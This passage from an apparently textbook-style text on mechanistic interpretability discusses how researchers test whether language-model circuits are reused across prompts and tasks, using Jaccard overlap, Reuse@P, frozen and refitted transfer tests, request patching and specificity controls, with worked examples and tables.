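The method needs a pair of models and finds only weights that training changed, so it would miss a mechanism that both models already had. The comparison may also understate the importance of heads relative to neurons, because Sun and colleagues copied all of a neuron's weights but only the query and output weights of a head. A head whose key or value weights changed could therefore look unimportant.

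Testing every neuron in Llama-2-13B exactly took more than 20 days of computing, whereas a gradient estimate took 28 seconds. Only about 49% of the top 1,000 neurons were the same under both methods, so components that a fast search ranks highly still need an exact test.

### The best layer to patch and the best layer to steer

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) reported surprising differences between the results of causal localisation and of editing. It challenged the idea that the layer where patching locates a fact is also the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues had used this idea in 2022, when they located factual recall in middle MLP layers and edited weights there.

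Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch with steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, they studied questions about who holds a position, such as head of state. Their models preferred a former holder unless the prompt included a date. Copying the last token's residual stream from the dated prompt into the undated one switched the preference in 72 to 85% of cases at the best layer. They then averaged the difference between the two states at that layer and used it as a steering vector, both there and at an early layer. The table gives the share of held-out cases in which steering switched the preference to the newer holder.

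| Model | Best layer to patch | Steering there | Early layer | Patching at early layer | Steering at early layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 23 of 28 | 46.9% | 2 | 9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23 of 28 | 53.8% | 2 | 5% | 66.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 30 of 32 | 32.4% | 3 | 1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 of 32 | 35.6% | 3 | 3% | 35.6% |

Steering at the early layer worked at least as well in every model, but the improvement was statistically significant only in Mistral. The patching results alone would have ruled out those layers.

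The two experiments insert different information, which could explain the mismatch. At layer 2 or 3, the last token's state probably contains little information about the date, so copying it has little effect. The steering vector comes from a much later layer, where that information is available, and adding it early lets the layers that follow use it. The late patching peaks are unsurprising for the same reason as in the function-vector study.

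Some of the early steering effect may be general disruption. A random vector of the same length, added at the best patching layer, switched 18 to 31% of cases in a larger set that wasn't held out. The real vector switched a larger share even at the early layer, but a random vector added there would be a fairer comparison.

A good intervention must also leave other behaviour unchanged. Hossain and colleagues found that steering at the early layer succeeded more often, but steering at the best patching layer was the most selective. In the model that Oskin trained, edits had fewer side effects at units that were usually either fully on or fully off, and tended to have more at units whose output was easy to translate into words. Neither a high patching score nor a readable label is therefore enough to choose where to edit a model.

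## Testing whether the same circuit is reused

After tracing a circuit on one set of prompts, researchers still have to test whether the model reuses it, which is the last step of the argument from concentration. They can find circuits separately for two prompts or tasks and count the components they share. They can also run one circuit on new prompts to check whether it still works, or copy an activation from one prompt into another to check whether the model uses it the same way. These tests often disagree, because a shared component can have a different function in each circuit, and two circuits can perform the same function with different components.

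### Counting shared components

The usual measure of overlap between circuits A and B is the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no components. To interpret values in between, we need to know how much two arbitrary circuits would share. Suppose two circuits in GPT-2 small each contain 16 of the model's 156 heads and MLP blocks, and share 9 of them. The index is 9/23, or 0.39. Two random sets of 16 would share only 16 × 16/156 = 1.6 components on average, so the overlap looks more than five times as large as expected by chance.

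But suppose each circuit consists of 10 of the 12 MLP blocks and 6 of the 144 heads. Two random sets with that composition would share, on average, 10 × 10/12 = 8.3 MLP blocks and 6 × 6/144 = 0.25 heads, or about 8.6 components in all, so an overlap of 9 is about what we would expect by chance.

The same thing happened in Li and Subramani's experiments. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 MLP blocks, their addition circuit contained 24 of them, and the circuits for the five other tasks contained about 21 on average. The addition circuit and a circuit of 21 blocks must share at least 19, and choosing blocks at random would give an average overlap between 19 and 20. The observed average was 20. This overlap shows that MLP blocks rank highly on every task in this model, but it isn't evidence of a particular connection between addition and the other tasks.

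Reuse@P measures overlap within a task. The researcher finds a circuit $C_i$ for each of $n$ prompts and lets $S_P$ be the set of components that appear in at least a fraction P of them. Then

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If four prompts have the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, e} and {a, f, g}, then at a threshold of 50%, $S_P$ contains a and b. These make up two-thirds of each of the first three circuits and a third of the last, so Reuse@50 is 58%. At a threshold of 100%, $S_P$ contains only a, and Reuse@100 is 33%.

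The threshold affects measured reuse in real models too. Li and Subramani found the median of 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks at the 50% threshold. With the same scoring method, mean reuse was 60.8% when a component had to appear in 85% of the circuits and 38.5% when it had to appear in all of them. For neurons, reuse was below 2% at the 75% threshold.

High reuse can also appear before a model is able to do the task. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through its training on about 4 trillion tokens. Reuse at the 95% threshold was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task. It then fell and stayed at or below 26% on every task for most of the remaining training. Accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks was near chance for most of that time, so the early model couldn't have had a working mechanism for those tasks, even though it relied on the same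 components from prompt to prompt.

### Two tasks with similar circuits

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* presents the best-known evidence for reuse across tasks, using GPT-2 Medium. In one task, the model reads a list of three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of one of them. Path patching found 28 important heads for this task and 29 for the indirect-object task. The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that were in either circuit, an overlap of 78% (the Jaccard index). Random sets of those sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads.

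The shared heads also seem to do similar work. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word, and later "mover" heads copy the answer to the output. The tasks differ in how the model guides the mover heads' attention. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads direct it away from the repeated name. In the colour task, other heads identify the object the question is about and direct the movers' attention to its colour.

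To check that this much overlap isn't typical of any two circuits, the researchers also traced a circuit for choosing a year later than a given one and another for recalling capitals. They report that the year circuit shared 3 of its 18 components with the indirect-object circuit, and the capitals circuit shared 4 of its 16. However, at least half of the components in each of these two circuits were MLP blocks, which the researchers had left out of the indirect-object circuit. Only the attention heads could therefore overlap, and the contrast is smaller when only heads are counted.

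| Task | Heads in its circuit | Also in the indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object | 28 | 25 (89%) |
| Capital of a country | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| A later year | 9 | 3 (33%) |

The colour task still has by far the highest overlap. But more than half of the heads used to recall a capital were also in the indirect-object circuit, even though recalling a capital has little in common with working out who received a drink. All four shared heads were movers, which suggests that the model uses movers in any task where it has to bring information from an earlier word to the end of the text.

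An intervention gave further evidence that the shared heads work together in the same way. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%.

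The higher accuracy isn't surprising, since the researchers had in effect marked which colours were wrong. The mover heads' response is more informative, because the researchers hadn't altered those heads' attention directly. These heads attended less to the wrong colours and promoted the right one about three times as strongly as before, as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

The two tasks may not share their most important heads in larger models. When the researchers compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, at least five of the top ten indirect-object heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role in the colour task, four as movers and one as a negative mover, though they were not among the top ten there. Comparing only the top-ten lists would therefore miss these shared heads.

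### Running one circuit on new prompts

Instead of comparing two circuits, a researcher can keep one and change the prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* did this with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. In one variant, the sentence "Mary was happy" comes between the two halves of the usual example, so that both names occur twice. In another, Mary's name occurs three times and John's twice. The right answer is still "Mary", but a circuit that rejects repeated names should no longer find it. These were the logit differences between the right and wrong names:

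| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

With three mentions, the original circuit scores more than twice as high as the model it is supposed to explain. This is a sign that something is wrong, even though the circuit appears to transfer very well.

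The researchers traced the problem to their test, which had replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. In the original circuit, only the second "John" is connected to the heads that detect repetition, because on the original prompts no other word needed to be. The replacement therefore cut the second "Mary" off from these heads. They could detect only that "John" was repeated, and later heads turned attention away from that name. In the full model, one of these later heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, whereas in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much.

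To describe what the model actually does, the researchers restored ten connections from the second "Mary", and another ten from the third when there was one. The expanded circuits reach 77% and 79% of the full model's logit difference. They keep all 26 original heads, and 92% and 85% of their edges come from the original circuit. Building on the original circuit makes a high overlap more likely, but the researchers also repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found no important heads that the original circuit lacked.

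The model still does better on these prompts when the first name in the sentence is Mary (a logit difference of 2.83) than when it is John (1.20). One of the shared heads, in layer 2, attends most to whichever name comes first. So the circuit is reused, but it doesn't carry out the simple rule that researchers inferred from the original prompts.

### Frozen and refitted interventions

A transfer test can be either frozen or refitted, as the two circuits in that experiment illustrate. A frozen test applies the original circuit, direction or set of heads unchanged to new prompts. In a refitted test, the researcher chooses again using the new prompts. If a refitted test succeeds, the model might be reusing the original mechanism, or the search might have found a different one in the same place.

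Suppose a direction at layer 5 switches the answers "dog" and "cat" and recovers 0.9 of the gap. In a frozen test, where the direction is applied unchanged to "red" and "blue", it recovers 0.05, but a new direction fitted to those words at layer 5 recovers 0.9 again. The refitted results alone would make the mechanism at layer 5 appear to generalise, when only the layer is the same. Thavarasa and Sukumar's answer-switching directions failed a frozen test in this way.

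The most common peak layer is weak evidence of reuse for the same reason a refitted test is. If a separate search on each prompt finds that the peak is always layer 5, then some intervention at layer 5 works on each prompt, but it may not be the same intervention every time.

Frozen tests can also mislead, either by succeeding because of an artefact, as the isolated indirect-object circuit did, or by failing because a reused component needs slightly different inputs. It therefore helps to run both frozen and refitted tests and to state exactly which parts were free to change. Researchers should score a refitted test on prompts not used in the fitting and compare it with a fit to shuffled answers, since a flexible enough search will find something that fits almost anywhere.

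Frozen transfer and overlap can disagree even when neither test contains an obvious error. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as grammar, and five tested what people use language for, such as reasoning and recalling facts. The circuits for grammar-like tasks overlapped little with the others, but they didn't overlap especially strongly with one another either, so judged by overlap there was no common grammar circuit.

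Hanna and colleagues also measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how well one task's circuit performs another task when the rest of the model is ablated. On this measure the two groups of tasks, form and use, did separate, because circuits did better on other tasks from their own group. This can't be explained by form tasks being easier for any fragment of a model, since both kinds of circuit would then have done better on them. They cautiously conclude that shared mechanisms for formal tasks may exist.

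### Exchanging activations between prompts

The third test checks whether an intermediate result from one prompt works in another, as it should if both prompts use the same mechanism. It doesn't require identifying a circuit first. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) applies this test to prompts that contain some information and a request to find part of it.

For example, the first prompt might contain a story about Alice in Lyon and a question about the city, while the second contains a story about Bob in Paris and a question about the main character. The experimenter copies the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second. If the patch has no effect, the model outputs "Bob". If the copied state already contains the first answer, the model outputs "Lyon". If the state contains only the question, the model should apply it to the new story and output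 "Paris", which is not the correct answer to either original prompt.

In Pythia-2.8B, patches before layer 13 had no effect, and patches after layer 27 mostly produced the first prompt's answer. We would expect both results at the last token of almost any model, as in the landmark example. The informative result came from patches at layers 15 and 16, which made the model answer the first prompt's question using the second prompt's story, as reliably as it answered ordinary questions.

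Variengien and Winsor call this request patching. They tried it on 15 tasks, including translation and reading computer code, in 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Models could do the task in 106 of the model-task pairs. In 98 of those, the combined answer reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to right answers. The main exception was a pattern-copying task in large models. The method also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the copied state represents more than the question's wording or position.

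The best layers were also concentrated. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, they fell between 39 and 43 on every task. Under the argument from concentration, this is very strong evidence of a reused circuit, because the same few layers gave nearly full recovery on many tasks.

The components were much less stable. Variengien and Winsor examined the heads and MLP blocks that directly affect the answer in Pythia-2.8B, and found that no single set was responsible on every prompt. Some heads retrieved the city from the story only when the city had a particular name, such as Cusco. The model therefore goes from the question to the answer at about the same depth each time, but uses different components. This is a counterexample to inferring a fixed circuit from a stable layer, though it comes from one task in one model. It also concerns only the components that act after the patched layer, so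 a fixed set of earlier heads could still be processing the question.

The experiments don't show that a request can be transferred between tasks, because both prompts always came from the same task. The same arrangement appeared in translation and question answering, but a model could represent requests quite differently in the two tasks.

Knowing the layer was still useful without knowing the circuit. Variengien and Winsor added misleading text to the stories, which made the model give the wrong city. They then copied in the state from a single clean prompt that asked the same question. This raised Pythia-12B's accuracy from 15.5% to 97.5% on the type of text that had misled it most.

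### Different circuits with the same function

The Cusco heads reflect a real difference between prompts, but in other cases circuits differ because of how researchers find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", then other tokens, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They divided the tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, then searched for circuits for each band and for a mixed set. They ran each search three times in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

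The circuits for different bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But edges found for only one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. The differences between bands therefore don't show that the model handles rare and common tokens differently.

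The search method explains much of this. It tests edges one at a time and keeps an edge only if removing it does noticeable harm. Suppose edges 1 and 2 carry the same information, so either is enough. If the search tests edge 1 first, it removes edge 1 and then has to keep edge 2. A tiny difference in the scores or the order of testing could reverse the result. The two circuits would then have a Jaccard index of 0, although they describe the same computation in the same model.

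Researchers should therefore compare a low overlap between tasks with the overlap between repeated searches on one task. If two searches on the same prompts have an overlap index of only 0.6, a value of 0.55 between two tasks is almost as high as the method allows.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised list. In six models, removing components confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests found differences in both structure and function. On the copying task, the tests could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. A smaller replication with subject–verb agreement gave similar results. But the circuits leave out token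 positions and features inside a component, so the bands could still differ there.

Their study also shows how easily a circuit can pass a transfer test. When they kept every outgoing edge of each selected component, instead of only the selected edges, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. Nearly all of these larger circuits would pass a test of reuse, because each contains much of the connecting structure that the search had removed.

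### Reused by the behaviour or used by everything

Components can recur on every prompt of a task because the model uses them for that task, or because it uses them for everything. Overlap within the task is the same in either case. To separate them, Li and Subramani compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit, then

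$$\text{specificity gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \text{average of } \Delta_A^B \text{ over the other tasks}$$

For example, suppose removing the circuit for capitals lowers accuracy on capitals by 50 points, while removing other circuits lowers it by 10 on average. The 40-point gap suggests that the circuit matters especially for capitals. If removing the other circuits lowered accuracy by 49 points on average, the gap would be 1 point, and the circuit would be barely more relevant to capitals than the others.

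The tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions. Each circuit contained the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. The table also shows necessity, which is the extra accuracy lost when the circuit is removed instead of a random set of parts, as a share of the model's normal accuracy.

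| Parts and scoring method | Median Reuse@50 | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks recurred from prompt to prompt, but zeroing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as zeroing the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons recurred across prompts. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave a similar pattern. Li and Subramani conclude that circuits of heads and MLP blocks are too coarse to isolate a task's mechanism, and that neuron circuits are too fine to describe the task as a whole.

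The result for heads and MLP blocks is a reason to be cautious about inferring reuse, but the gap of 0.7 points probably makes these components look more general than they are. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contained all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. A model without MLP blocks is unlikely to do anything well, so removing this circuit would ruin the other tasks even if addition also had its own mechanism. When removing either of two circuits eliminates nearly all of a task's accuracy, the gap has to be close to zero. With circuits of only 1% of the components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

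The random control was meant to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, all from outside it. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, no MLP blocks remained outside the circuit, so the control can't have had the same composition. Part of the measured necessity may therefore come from removing MLP blocks in general.

Differences in size also complicate the neuron results. In Gemma 2 2B, the colour-question circuit had about 6,900 neurons and the one for the harder science questions had only about 170. Removing the larger set would probably do more damage on any task. But size can't explain why removing those 170 neurons cut accuracy on the science task by more than half, while removing other tasks' circuits, most of them much larger, cut it by less than a third.

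### What the shared parts do

Seventeen components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits for Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head, in layer 4, attended mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text, which heads often do when they aren't contributing anything. Another, in layer 15, attended to the digits in addition problems, the true and false values in logic problems, and the names in indirect-object sentences. It seems to collect whatever information the current task needs. A head like this is reusable in a strong sense, but we would learn little about how the model adds numbers from finding it.

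These shared parts aren't confined to early layers, where models do much of their general-purpose processing. The three heads are in layers 4, 9 and 15 of 28. In Gemma 2 2B, which has one MLP block in each of its 26 layers, the addition circuit shared an average of 20 MLP blocks with each other circuit. A peak in the middle of the network therefore needs the same comparison with unrelated tasks as an early one.

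Li and Subramani also removed the parts of each circuit that another task's circuit lacked. For most tasks, removing these exclusive components damaged other tasks at least as much as the task they came from. The exception was addition, where removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Even when circuits share most of their components, a small remainder can be specific to one task, and a single overlap figure would not show this.

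The parts that recur on every prompt may not be the ones that produce the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. For indirect objects, 256 features appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts. Removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top-ranked features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20.

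They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each prompt's own set of features was at least four times as large as the shared set. But the conclusion is plausible, because prompts built from a few templates share their sentence structure as well as the task. A study that kept only the features found on most prompts could therefore describe the templates rather than the task.

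### A specificity control for a stable layer

To show that a stable peak comes from a circuit reused by one behaviour, the researcher has to compare that behaviour with others. The other tasks should have similar prompts, similar difficulty and circuits of similar size. The researcher then removes each circuit, measures accuracy on every task, and repeats this with random sets that contain the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. The removals should be small enough to leave accuracy above chance, or every circuit will look equally important.

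Suppose a model's modal layer is layer 2 for both recalling capitals and addition. The researcher divides the two circuits into the components they share and those that belong to only one, and finds these drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Components removed | Capitals | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the capitals circuit | 40 | 5 |
| Only in the addition circuit | 6 | 45 |
| Shared by both | 55 | 60 |
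| Random set of the same size | 4 | 4 |

Both tasks have components of their own. The evidence for this is stronger because both rows show a difference; if only the capitals row had, capitals might just have been the more fragile task. The researcher can now check which components at layer 2 produce the peak. If they belong only to the capitals circuit, the peak is evidence of a mechanism for capitals. If they are shared, layer 2 would probably have been the modal layer for many other tasks too.

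As with peak layers, the result depends on the comparison tasks. In GPT-2 Medium, the mover heads in the indirect-object circuit would look general-purpose if compared against the colour task, but fairly specific if compared against the year task. These heads may be used across a family of tasks that involve copying from earlier in the text, and a researcher would need comparison tasks inside and outside that family to find where it ends.
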